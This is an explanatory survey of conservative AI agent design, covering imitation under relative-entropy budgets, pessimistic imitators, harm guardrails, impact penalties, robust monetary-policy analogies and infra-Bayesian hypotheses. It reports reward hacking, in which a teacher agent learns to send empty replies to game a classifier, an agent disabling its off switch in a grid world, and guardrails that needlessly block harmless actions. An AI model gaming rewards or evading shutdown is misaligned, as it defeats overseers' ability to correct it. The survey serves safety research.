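1. In a new situation, a Bayesian imitator can't be sure what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take.
2. An agent seeking reward can find those actions and make them far more likely.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them ("search for whatever earns the most reward").
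4. An imitator that favours simple explanations is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

Their proof uses the same trick as Cohen and Hutter's doom models, with the opposite effect. For every model of the person, the imitator's model class contains a variant that behaves identically until some event first happens, then maximises reward. If the variant's program is longer by Δ bits, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Data from before the event cannot change this ratio. Once the event occurs, the agent can adopt the reward-maximising policy for a total penalty of at most about 0.69Δ nats.

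If Δ is 1,000 bits, the switch uses at most 693 nats of the budget. A smaller budget might prevent it, but a designer who thinks in nats per action could easily allow it, since 693 nats spread over a million actions is only 0.0007 nats each. More training data helps very little. It raises the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

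They don't attribute this to relative entropy. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. If the designer limited that distance instead, the agent would raise the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the base policy copied the trusted person perfectly.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. One copy of the model played a student. The agent played a teacher and earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each of the student's replies, based on how positive an automatic classifier rated it. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or word fragments). Mixtral was also the base policy, and the researchers built the agent so that it couldn't exceed its budget for the whole conversation. They ran four experiments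 with a budget of 10 nats and three with a budget of 20, but discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because the agent had learned too little.

The teacher learned to say nothing. When the student also said nothing, the classifier rated the empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more replies. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early on to establish the silence, after which staying silent used almost none. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it managed this only some of the time.

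Behaviour with a one-in-22,000 chance under the base policy uses about 10 nats of the budget. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." The agent therefore probably diverged from human behaviour by more than its budget. In paired comparisons, GPT-3.5 chose the untrained model's conversation over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget didn't make empty replies rarer, and with 20 nats it made them more common.

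The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little penalty, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It doesn't test the third step, because silence is simple for reasons other than earning the most reward. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, and Cohen and colleagues say that both the model and the training were too weak to show the failure their theorem describes.

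A designer using this method has to supply a base policy worth staying close to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a model trained on human text learns to imitate many kinds of people, including some who deceive others or put their own survival first. The designer also has to limit the total relative entropy from the base policy over the agent's whole lifetime. A sign of failure is a burst of relative entropy followed by repetitive behaviour that adds almost none, and a per-token average would hide this pattern.

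### An imitator that may refuse to choose

Cohen and colleagues propose a repair that uses a more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator ranks its models of the person by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.

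Suppose it keeps two models, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Action | First model | Second model | Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.2 |
| Delete the file | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 |

The pessimistic imitator's probabilities add up to 0.8, so the person decides what to do the other 20% of the time. An agent that has to stay close to the Bayesian imitator can raise the 2% chance of deleting the file, but one that has to stay close to the pessimistic imitator can't delete it at all.

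If α is smaller than δ times the true model's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator always keeps the true model and so never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent within a given budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the person, which the Bayesian imitator didn't guarantee.

The designer has to supply a model class that contains the person's true policy, and someone to answer the agent's questions. In the worst case, the models disagree so much that no action has a positive probability, and the agent can't act by itself. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubes of the chances of asking at each step is finite. The chance of asking therefore tends to zero, but it could fall as slowly as roughly 1/t^(1/3) at step t, which is still 1% at the millionth step.

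In one example, the imitator copies a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. It starts with about half a million models of the travel agent's choices, including the true policy, as the theory requires. Over 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator for a large language model. A related practical method, from *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), draws an output from a group of models and is more likely to accept it if even the lowest probabilities the models assign to it are reasonable. After a set number of rejections, the system gives no answer. Cohen and colleagues think a group of models may be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to rely on such a group where catastrophe is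 possible, because all the models might fail to account for the same possibility.

Pessimism about the reward might make the relative-entropy penalty unnecessary. Ordinary reward models may overrate unfamiliar answers, so *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned one to be pessimistic. Language models trained on the pessimistic rewards did better without the penalty, whereas those trained on ordinary rewards did much better with it.

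### Putting an upper limit on the chance of harm

An agent that imitates a person avoids everything the person wouldn't do, including actions that would be harmless or better. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) proposes a narrower restriction. A separate system, called a guardrail, estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Because the true world model is unknown, the guardrail looks for a model that is cautious but still plausible.

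Suppose the guardrail has four world models and is considering one action.

| World model | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

Averaging over the models gives a 6% chance of harm. Bengio and colleagues' first method instead picks the model with the largest product of weight and chance of harm. That model is C, so the guardrail uses C's 50% chance of harm as its upper limit.

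The bound holds whenever the true model has at least as much weight as the selected one, because the true model's product is no larger than the selected model's, so its chance of harm can't be larger either. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the true model's weight approaches 1, so this condition is eventually met. But the theorem gives no estimate of how much data that takes. If D were the true model in the example, the limit of 0.5 would be too low.

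The second method doesn't need independent data. The guardrail keeps a set of models by the same rule as the pessimistic imitator, and its limit is the highest chance of harm under any of them. In the example, with α = 0.1 the guardrail keeps A and B, and the limit is 0.01. With α = 0.05 it also keeps C, which raises the limit to 0.5, and with α = 0.01 it keeps all four and the limit is 0.9. As long as α is smaller than δ times the true model's starting weight, the limit holds for every action at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ.

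The bound assumes realizability and can fail without it. Suppose the guardrail has only the coin agent's two models, which put the chance of heads at 0.9 and 0.4, and "harm" means losing a bet on tails. With α = 0.001, the guardrail drops the 0.9 model after about 30 typical tosses. Its upper bound on the chance of harm is then 0.4, although the true chance is 0.6.

Someone also has to define harm and give the guardrail information about it. If a person or machine records harm, the guardrail can't distinguish a model of actual harm from a model of recorded harm as long as the records are accurate. With a small enough α, it probably keeps both models. If the designer counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then try to block the first attempt at tampering.

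### How the guardrail blocks harmless actions

If the true model starts with little weight, α has to be tiny, just as the pessimistic agent's β had to be close to 1. The guardrail can then block an action because of even a very unlikely model, and observations may never rule that model out because testing it would require the blocked action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions.

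They tested the guardrails in a simple game. In each of up to 25 rounds, the agent chooses one of ten actions, each with ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden list determines which features add to the reward, which also varies at random. If the reward exceeds a fixed level, the game explodes and ends. The agent knows each action's features but has to learn which ones matter. With ten features, there are 1,024 possible lists.

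Over 10,000 games, the second method's results depended heavily on α. When α was near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the second method did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the models, though sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The first method was as overcautious as the second with a low α. In this game, searching for a cautious model had no clear advantage over averaging, although the true model was always available.

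A guardrail with a perfect estimate of harm can still fail if its limit is too loose. Many agents still died under a guardrail that used the true list but allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion. Twenty-five actions at that limit would have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

A high share of blocked actions suggests that the agent is overcautious, especially if people then carry out those actions without harm. If the actions it permits cause harm more often than the limit allows, the true model is probably missing from the set, either because α is too high or because the model class never contained it.

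### Later work on blocking harm

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail around a system that only makes predictions and gains nothing from their consequences. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more. A threshold of about 2.3 would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or from 50% to 91%. The risk from several answers below the threshold can still add up, so the designer sets a separate limit for the whole deployment.

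The paper's main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that exceeds this overall limit even with the guardrail in place. At each level of training error, some share of the possible predictors is dangerous before training starts. Under the theorem, the risk is at most the largest of these shares multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase any of them. The paper gives reasons to expect both numbers to be small but doesn't measure them.

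This guarantee is relative to what a Bayesian would believe given the data, whereas the 2024 bound concerned the chance of harm under the true world model. The guarantee does not cover harm that the data give no reason to expect. The guardrail also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. If the system takes actions rather than answering questions, the designer needs to supply a cautious default action.

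A designer can also set the threshold from labelled examples, without a world model. *CORA* (2026) does this for agents that operate mobile apps. It gives each proposed action a risk score and picks the highest threshold that keeps the share of harmful actions let through within a chosen limit. The calculation adds one imaginary harmful action as a margin. With 999 labelled actions and a limit of 1%, at most nine harmful ones may get through. With only 50, the imaginary action alone puts the share above the limit, so the agent would have to block everything.

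The result limits the average rate of harm, not the risk of each action, and relies on new cases resembling the labelled ones. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, notes that a guardrail could meet such a guarantee by blocking every action. Ray adds that once blocking changes what the agent proposes next, data from an unrestricted agent may no longer show how well the guardrail works.

### Preserving what the agent could still achieve

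Both guardrails require a definition of harm. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) avoid this requirement with attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that greatly change what the agent could achieve. Breaking a machine, for example, makes many goals harder to reach, probably including the one the designer should have given the agent. If the agent can still reach those goals, the designer can correct a wrong reward later.

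The designer supplies a baseline action, usually doing nothing, and a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total reward of type i that the agent could earn if it took action a in situation s and then pursued only that reward. The agent maximises

r(s, a) − k × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)| / Σ Q_i(s, nothing),

where r is the reward the designer gave it and k is the strength of the penalty.

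Suppose an agent that does nothing could still earn 10, 8 and 6 on three auxiliary rewards. A short route to its goal earns 1 but breaks a vase, which changes these values to 10, 2 and 5. A longer route earns 0.9 and changes them to 10, 8 and 5.5. The penalties are 7k/24 for the short route and 0.5k/24 for the long one. With k = 0.67, the short route is worth 0.80 and the long one 0.89, so the agent takes the long route. If k were below about 0.37, it would take the short route and break the vase.

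The penalty also applies when the agent becomes more able to earn auxiliary rewards. This discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown, since an agent that has been switched off can't earn anything.

Turner and colleagues tested variants of the design in five small grid worlds and found that the agent's behaviour depended on the baseline used for comparison. An agent that compared each outcome with the starting state interfered with a moving pallet, because it treated ordinary change as something to prevent. An agent that compared each outcome with a world in which it had never acted rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be destroyed. The full design makes a new comparison between acting and not acting at each step, and it got the best result in all five worlds.

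A version without a planning model disabled its off switch. It compared only the next step, and since it could still disable the switch one step later, waiting looked almost as good as disabling it now. With the default settings, the penalty was 1 instead of the 250 that a comparison with actual shutdown would have given. Too strong a penalty makes the agent useless. With k above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because doing so ended the episode and any chance of earning more auxiliary rewards.

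This design hedges against a wrong reward, but not against a wrong world model. The agent calculates the penalty from its own predictions, so if it wrongly believes that a cleaning fluid is harmless, it assigns no penalty to pouring the fluid over a machine. The planning agents in the grid worlds had perfect models, so those experiments did not test this problem. In practice, a wrong model would show up as damage after actions with low penalties, and too strong a penalty would show up as unfinished tasks.

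*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the design to language models. Its method replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models, and penalises actions whose scores differ from the baseline action's. It adjusts the penalty as it runs to keep the rate of violations near a target. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure with five overseers, all copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives averages over ten games of 100 steps.

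| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target reduced violations without a clear loss of reward, while the strictest reduced reward by about a quarter. The baseline has a perfect record by definition, because the researchers chose the action with the fewest violations as the baseline and counted only violations beyond that number.

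Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong, and a target of 5% allows five violations in a hundred steps, however serious each one is.

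## Choosing which errors to guard against

A hedging agent is protected only against the errors in its robustness set, which someone has to choose. The set is in effect a second model that describes how the baseline model might be wrong, and it can be misspecified too. The clearest examples come from monetary policy, where economists have built different sets around the same small models and compared the results.

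### Leaving out the error that matters

Sims complained in 2001 that early studies of robust monetary policy guarded against the wrong errors. The three studies he criticized, one of them by Onatski and Stock, used models that hold only while the economy stays near its normal state, and examined errors in details such as the models' coefficients. Sims thought two other unknowns were probably much more important: whether steady inflation permanently raises or lowers output, and how easily falling prices could feed on themselves until the central bank lost control of them.

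A central bank can lose control this way because it can't cut interest rates much below zero. If it aims for very low inflation, a surprise can push its rate close to zero. Sims argued that from then on, the government's budget decisions determine the price level. All three studies ignored both the limit and the government's role. The Federal Reserve reached the limit in December 2008 and kept its rate near zero for seven years, but no deflationary spiral followed.

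Guarding against coefficient errors can make this omission more serious. Suppose a central bank normally sets a rate of 4%, and inflation averages one percentage point below target over a year. With Onatski and Stock's numbers, a bank that trusts its model would cut the rate by 2.71 points, to 1.29%. Under their most aggressive robust policy, it would cut the rate by 6.42 points, to −2.42%, which is impossible in practice. The robust policy therefore relies more heavily on the assumption, built into every model in its set, that the rate can fall as far as the policy requires.

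Sims also pointed out that the way a designer writes a model can hide an error. The three studies described departures from a normal state and treated the normal state as known. In the earlier example of an agent that cancels a disturbance without knowing exactly how strong its action is, the best response on average was 12/13 of the disturbance. If the disturbance is usually 10 and is now 11, the agent should choose about 10.15, whereas ignoring uncertainty gives 11. A designer who treats the usual action of 10 as settled, and applies the uncertainty only to the extra 1, gets about 10.92. This reduces the action by only one eleventh as much as it should.

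In Sims's view, economists hesitate to put probabilities on publicly disputed questions and tend to assert their own opinions instead. A designer with the same habit would leave out of the set exactly those assumptions that informed people disagree about. Calling the result robust would then draw attention away from the omitted assumptions.

### A set with the wrong shape

A set of possible errors can cover the right part of the model and still describe the errors there badly. Onatski and Williams showed this with the two-equation model of the US economy that Onatski and Stock had used. They let an adversary add shocks of any pattern to both equations, up to a limit on their total size, and then raised that limit indefinitely. The rule that best withstands such shocks raises the interest rate by 3.10 points for each point of inflation and by 1.41 points for each point of the output gap.

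They then considered a more ordinary doubt, that the model might have wrongly left out some delayed effects, and re-estimated it with an extra quarter of delay in several places. The table shows how the output gap responds when the real interest rate is one point higher. The last row comes from an economy that the robust rule destabilises.

| Version of the model | Effect in the next quarter | Further direct effect a quarter later | Sum |
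|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.10 | None | −0.10 |
| Estimated again | −0.32 | +0.24 | −0.08 |
| Unstable under the robust rule | −0.51 | +0.41 | −0.10 |

In the unstable version, interest rates have about the same total direct effect as in the original, but the effect is much stronger at first and then largely reverses. The data are only weak evidence against this version, which lies within the 20% confidence region around the new estimates, a region so small that the true coefficients are probably outside it. Yet the robust rule's expected loss in this version is infinite. A version of the rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, with responses of 1.5 and 0.5, keeps the economy stable throughout at least the 60% region.

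A simpler problem shows why this happens. Suppose a controller must keep some quantity at zero. When the quantity deviates by x, the controller responds with kx, which subtracts bkx from the deviation. The next deviation is then (1 − bk)x plus any new shock. In the baseline model, b is 1. If the designer worries only about shocks, the best choice is k = 1, which removes every deviation in one step. But if b is really 2.1, that controller turns a deviation of 1 into −1.1, then 1.21, and the swings keep growing. A controller with k = 0.5 removes only half of each deviation under the baseline, but it remains stable as long as b is below 4.

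The model's error in this problem is (b − 1)kx, so a stronger response (a larger k) makes the error larger. A set of shocks gives the adversary the same budget whatever k is, so it leaves out the danger of responding too strongly. In a 2002 draft of their paper, Onatski and Williams conclude that nobody can judge the size of such an error before choosing a policy. They add that for any policy rule, one can construct a set of models against which that rule is best. Calling a policy robust is therefore uninformative unless one also describes the set.

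### Too broad, or aimed at the wrong thing

If a specific set of errors can leave out so much, a designer might prefer to guard against errors of every kind. *Avoiding Nash Inflation* (Tetlow and von zur Muehlen, 2003) compares this approach with two narrower ones, using Thomas Sargent's account of how US inflation rose in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s.

In their simulated economy, unemployment averages 5% and falls only when inflation is higher than the public expects. The public correctly anticipates the central bank's inflation target, so the bank can't lower unemployment by raising the target, but it doesn't know this. It fits a straight line to past inflation and unemployment, giving recent data more weight, and chooses the target that seems to minimise the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment. The best target is zero. But if the bank comes to believe that unemployment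 equals 10 minus inflation, it aims for 5% inflation, the public comes to expect 5%, and unemployment stays where it was. Eventually a run of chance shocks makes the apparent trade-off vanish, the bank brings inflation back to about zero, and the cycle begins again.

Tetlow and von zur Muehlen gave the bank three ways of doubting its line:

- A Bayesian bank allows for the statistical uncertainty in the line's slope and intercept.
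- A bank with a broad set imagines an adversary who can add an error of any origin to predicted unemployment.
- A bank with a narrow set plans for the worst slope and intercept within a chosen number of standard errors.

Each simulation ran for 5,000 periods with the same shocks, and the first 1,000 periods were discarded. The table gives the average loss relative to that of a bank that trusts its latest estimates.

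| Policy | Setting | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the latest estimates | | 1.00 |
| Bayesian | Standard errors as estimated | 1.07 |
| Bayesian | Standard errors multiplied by 5 | 1.26 |
| Broad set | Strong fear | 1.64 |
| Broad set | Close to the greatest possible fear | 2.52 |
| Narrow set | 0.2 standard errors | 1.10 |
| Narrow set | 0.25 standard errors | 0.79 |
| Narrow set | 2 standard errors | 0.90 |
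| Zero inflation target throughout | | 0.77 |
| 5% inflation throughout | | 1.54 |

Guarding against the broad set of errors did harm at every setting tested, and even mild fear raised the loss by 3%. Hedging against an error of unknown origin made the bank rely more on its mistaken belief that inflation reduces unemployment. A bank that holds this belief and fears extra unemployment aims for more inflation. By the paper's formula, a bank that believes unemployment is 10 minus inflation raises its inflation target from 5% to about 9.2% under strong fear.

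The narrow set worked because its worst case included the possibility that inflation might do little to reduce unemployment. Once the range of slopes extends to zero, the inflation target with the best worst-case outcome for the bank is zero. A range of 0.2 standard errors was too narrow to reach zero. Inflation crept up, but the slope estimate didn't become much less precise, so the range never widened enough to correct the mistake.

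Doubting the right part of the model isn't enough. The Bayesian bank doubted the same slope and intercept, but it treated the drift in its estimates as random sampling error, although its own policy was causing it. With its standard errors multiplied by 10, the bank never left the high-inflation state, and its loss was 1.53.

These results come from one artificial economy, and the bank with the narrow set had the advantage of knowing where its model might be wrong. Unlike the others, it also centred its range on the average of all its past estimates. With a range of zero, that bank's loss was 1.22, so allowing for doubt about the coefficients more than accounts for the improvement. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen conclude that a policymaker needs a rough idea of where its model is wrong before robust methods will reliably help.

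### Events that the baseline rules out

Relative entropy also excludes any alternative that gives a positive probability to an event the baseline rules out. Such an alternative is infinitely far from the baseline, so no finite budget lets the adversary choose it. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) shows that a constraint agent's worst case has the same form as the multiplier rule's. Both only reweight the baseline's probabilities, so a probability of zero stays at zero.

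Suppose the coin in the betting game could land on its edge, in which case anyone who had bet would lose 1,000. The agent's baseline gives heads a probability of 0.4. With λ = 0.203, a multiplier agent values a bet on tails at 0.10 if its baseline rules out the edge, but at about −864 if its baseline gives the edge a chance of one in a trillion. A constraint agent with a budget of 0.02 can raise that one-in-a-trillion chance only to about one in a thousand, which makes the bet worth about −0.8, and it can't raise a chance of zero.

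Few designers could say whether such an event deserves a probability of zero or one in a trillion, yet the agent's choice depends on the answer. The way engineers store a model can also set the probability to zero by accident. Watson and Holmes represent the baseline by a collection of random samples and find the worst case by reweighting them. An event with a one-in-a-million chance will be missing from 10,000 samples about 99% of the time, and reweighting can't add it.

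Watson and Holmes also describe an older kind of set, the contamination neighbourhood. It contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to the baseline and weight ε to some other distribution. With ε = 0.001, the edge can have a probability of up to one in a thousand even if its baseline probability is zero, so the bet is again worth about −0.8. This avoids the problem of zero probabilities, but someone still has to include the edge among the possible outcomes and say how bad it would be.

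The pessimistic agent can guard against an event that its leading model rules out, but its safety bound holds only if the true world is on its list of models with a starting weight above zero. Cohen and Hutter regard this assumption as innocuous for a list of all the world models that a program could represent. No computer could handle such a list, so an agent built in practice would have a shorter one.

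The agent might keep some protection even if its class of models doesn't include the true one. If its belief settles on a wrong model, the doom versions of that model keep their weight relative to it. But Cohen and Hutter's proof of a limit on how far those weights can fall assumes that the true model is in the class.

### Doubting the set itself

A designer who distrusts one robustness set could hedge over several. Under the maxmin rule, this is the same as using one larger set, because the worst case over several sets is the worst case over all the models they contain. The larger set still omits any model that was in none of the original sets. The designer could instead weight the sets by plausibility, but the weights may be wrong. Using relative entropy to guard against errors in the weights requires another baseline, which again excludes some possibilities.

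Every level of doubt therefore rests on an assumption. To describe a model's possible errors, for example, Onatski and Williams had to choose which variables might explain them and which statistical tests to apply. They found no easy way to make these choices, and they warn that using more general assumptions instead can enormously enlarge the set of possible errors.

Hedging may still be useful despite the regress. An ordinary Bayesian agent has the same difficulty, since somebody chose its model class, and a designer can reasonably stop adding levels when further levels wouldn't change what the agent does. But a guarantee that holds for every model in a set can't show that the set is adequate. Designers mainly respond by enlarging the set, building it from the model's past errors, or adding a fallback that doesn't depend on the set.

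### Larger sets

Enlarging the set of possible errors helps when it adds the doubt that matters, as it did for the bank whose range grew from 0.2 to 0.25 standard errors. Every further widening increased the loss, from 0.79 to 0.84 at one standard error and 0.97 at three, because inflation became more volatile. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if the set is too large, little of value can be said about the decision.

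A worst-case (maxmin) rule can't rank policies whose worst cases are equally bad, as when every available policy has an infinite loss under some model in the set. Cohen and Hutter's agent would then defer to its mentor, so too large a set of models would make it defer constantly. They also cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which a learning agent that always assumed the worst did more harm than good.

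Guarding against larger errors of one kind also does not ensure protection against errors of another kind. Onatski and Williams obtained their fragile rule by letting the budget for shocks grow without limit, but a small change in the coefficients still made it fail.

### Sets built from past errors

A designer can instead look at the baseline's past errors. This would help the coin agent, because a set built around its unexplained surplus of heads would include the true coin.

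Onatski and Williams tried this on their model of the US economy. They estimated how its past errors depended on earlier inflation, output and interest rates, and used the estimates to make 5,000 random draws of the patterns the model might be missing. A Bayesian policymaker minimised the average loss over these draws. A worst-case policymaker minimised the largest loss from any combination of patterns in which each part stayed within a range containing half the draws.

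The Bayesian policymaker was somewhat more cautious than one who trusted the model. For the worst-case policymaker, every rule could make the economy unstable. In the 2002 draft, when Onatski and Williams kept only the 1% of draws closest to no error, the worst-case loss under Taylor's rule was still ten times the loss without uncertainty.

Some of this comes from how they assembled the set. Output may affect inflation quickly in some draws and after a delay in others. If the designer sets a separate range for each effect, the set also includes an economy with both effects at full strength, which the data don't support. Onatski and Williams acknowledge that ignoring how the effects are related may inflate the uncertainty dramatically.

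The most damaging errors involved very slow movements in the economy, which the data measure poorly. Onatski and Williams thought their model was unsuited to such movements, so they repeated the analysis using only fluctuations lasting 6 to 32 quarters. In the draft, this reversed the main finding, and nearly all the robust rules became less aggressive than the ordinary optimal one. They had good reasons for the restriction, but whether robust policy should be bold or cautious depended on their judgement about which errors to count rather than on the data.

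Past errors also provide no information about situations that have never occurred. Cohen and Hutter make this point about earlier robust agents, which need approximately correct probabilities for what happens after every action in every situation. To learn these from experience, an agent would have to observe every failure it is supposed to avoid. Records of past errors therefore help most with common mistakes and least with the rare disasters that worry safety researchers.

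### A fallback that doesn't depend on the set

A mentor or a safe default action can avoid the regress only if the agent first hands over control. A person can respond to dangers that the agent never considered, but Cohen and Hutter's agent uses its own models to decide when to defer. If all the models it keeps omit a danger, it may carry on without asking.

The trigger therefore has to come from outside the set. A person could review the agent's actions on a schedule, or an alarm could compare outcomes with fixed limits. In Tetlow and von zur Muehlen's simulation, an alarm based on the precision of the bank's estimates might have stayed silent while inflation slowly rose, because precision hardly changed. An alarm that went off whenever inflation exceeded 3% would have detected the problem without any model of its cause.

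Such an alarm reacts only after something measurable has gone wrong, so it suits slow, reversible damage better than sudden catastrophe. For irreversible actions, the designer needs a restriction that applies beforehand, such as human approval. The fallback also needs to be safe in the situation the set left out. For example, a central bank whose fallback is to cut interest rates would have no fallback once rates reached zero.

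These safeguards still rest on assumptions, but their assumptions differ from the set's. If the set and the alarm each miss a danger 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, both miss it only 1% of the time. The failures probably won't be independent if the same team chose the set and the alarm with the same dangers in mind.

### Checking a proposed set

A reviewer can examine a proposed set without knowing the true model:

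1. List what all the models in the set have in common. This includes outcomes with zero probability, quantities treated as known and effects left out altogether. People who disagree with the designer are the best source of objections to the list.

2. Test the policy on models from outside the set, alongside a simple policy. For each one, find the smallest change that causes failure and ask how strongly the data count against it. This is the test that exposed the robust interest-rate rule.

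3. Try several widths, starting from zero. The narrow set in the inflation study had losses of 1.22, 1.23 and 1.10 at widths of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 standard errors. A reviewer who stopped there would have rejected the approach just before it started to work.

4. Find out which outcomes drive the choice. Watson and Holmes suggest plotting how much of an action's expected loss comes from its worst outcomes. In their example of breast cancer screening, roughly the worst 10% of outcomes account for most of it, so errors in those probabilities matter most. They also suggest an upper limit on the set's size, at the point where 99% of the worst-case weight falls on 1% of the samples. With 10,000 samples, a mere 100 would then determine the worst case.

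5. Change the kind of set. Watson and Holmes analyse a made-up decision about whether to fund a vaccine, in which keeping the existing policy has a slightly lower expected loss but a wider spread of outcomes. With a relative-entropy set, even a tiny budget makes the vaccine look better. When they instead vary the probabilities at random in all directions, the existing policy remains the likelier winner.

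6. If the preferred action changes, check how much is at stake. In the screening example, small changes to the model altered which of six schedules came out best, but the schedules' expected losses were nearly equal. A designer can tolerate that kind of sensitivity much more easily than a small change that turns an acceptable loss into a disaster.

7. Plant an error that the set omits and run the whole system in simulation. The reviewer should record whether the fallback takes over, and whether it does so before the damage becomes irreversible. Someone other than the designer should choose the error.

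## Using hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified

A designer who can't describe a process completely may still know something reliable about it, such as an average. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning that works with such partial knowledge. Each hypothesis fixes some features of the world and allows anything consistent with them, and the agent learns which hypothesis holds. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) proposed the theory and gives the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0. An agent can learn and use that property even if it could never model the remaining bits.

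Partial hypotheses would help the coin agent. Suppose that instead of its two models, 0.9 and 0.4, it considers two ranges for the chance of heads, 0.55 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.45. The chance may change from toss to toss within the range. The real coin, at 0.6, fits the higher range, although the agent has no model that puts the chance at exactly 0.6. After enough tosses, the agent can reject the lower range and bet on heads. It can then expect to earn at least 0.1 a round on average, and it actually averages 0.2.

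Partial hypotheses are also useful when the world contains other learners, because the agent's model class may not include them. For example, AIXI's model class does not include another AIXI. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that in a game, a strategy that does well against every opponent in a class may itself lie outside that class. If an opponent uses such a strategy, a hypothesis that specifies only some features of its behaviour could still be true.

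### Credal sets and the robust bandit game

A credal set is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means it includes its boundary, and "convex" means it includes every mixture of its members. Requiring convexity doesn't change the agent's choices, because a mixture's expected utility can't be lower than that of the worst distribution in the mixture. For the coin, the chances of heads from 0.55 to 0.7 form a credal set.

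An ordinary world model assigns one distribution over outcomes to each action, whereas a partial hypothesis assigns each action a credal set. Researchers study how agents learn such hypotheses in a game called a robust bandit, where a "bandit" is a repeated choice among actions with uncertain rewards. Before the game, an imagined adversary picks the true hypothesis h* from a class the learner knows, but doesn't reveal which one it is. In each round t:

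1. the learner picks an action x_t;
2. the adversary picks any distribution P_t from the credal set h*(x_t);
3. the learner sees an outcome y_t drawn from P_t;
4. the learner receives the reward r(x_t, y_t).

The adversary may use everything that has happened so far, including the learner's latest action. An action's guaranteed value is therefore its worst expected reward under the true hypothesis:

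v*(x) = min over P in h*(x) of E_P[r(x, y)].

Let V* be the highest guaranteed value of any action. The learner's regret over T rounds is

R_T = T V* − E[Σ r(x_t, y_t)].

The learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T no matter what the adversary does, because its average reward then approaches or exceeds V*.

This standard is weaker than doing as well as possible, because it compares the learner with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do, and who therefore prepares for the worst. The usual standard compares the learner with the best action for the actual environment, or the best fixed action in hindsight. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) avoid the hindsight comparison because, in some problems where the agent makes a series of decisions in each episode, every learner's regret against the best choice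 in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length.

Under the weaker standard, if several hypotheses in the class are true at once, a successful learner's average reward must still approach or exceed the highest reward that any of them guarantees. A designer can therefore include vague hypotheses as a precaution without lowering the required reward when a more precise one is true.

### A law about averages

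*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives an example about traffic lights. Two roads leave a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. Residents make a fixed number of leisure trips on average. How they divide these trips between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves, and the agent has no reliable model of that split.

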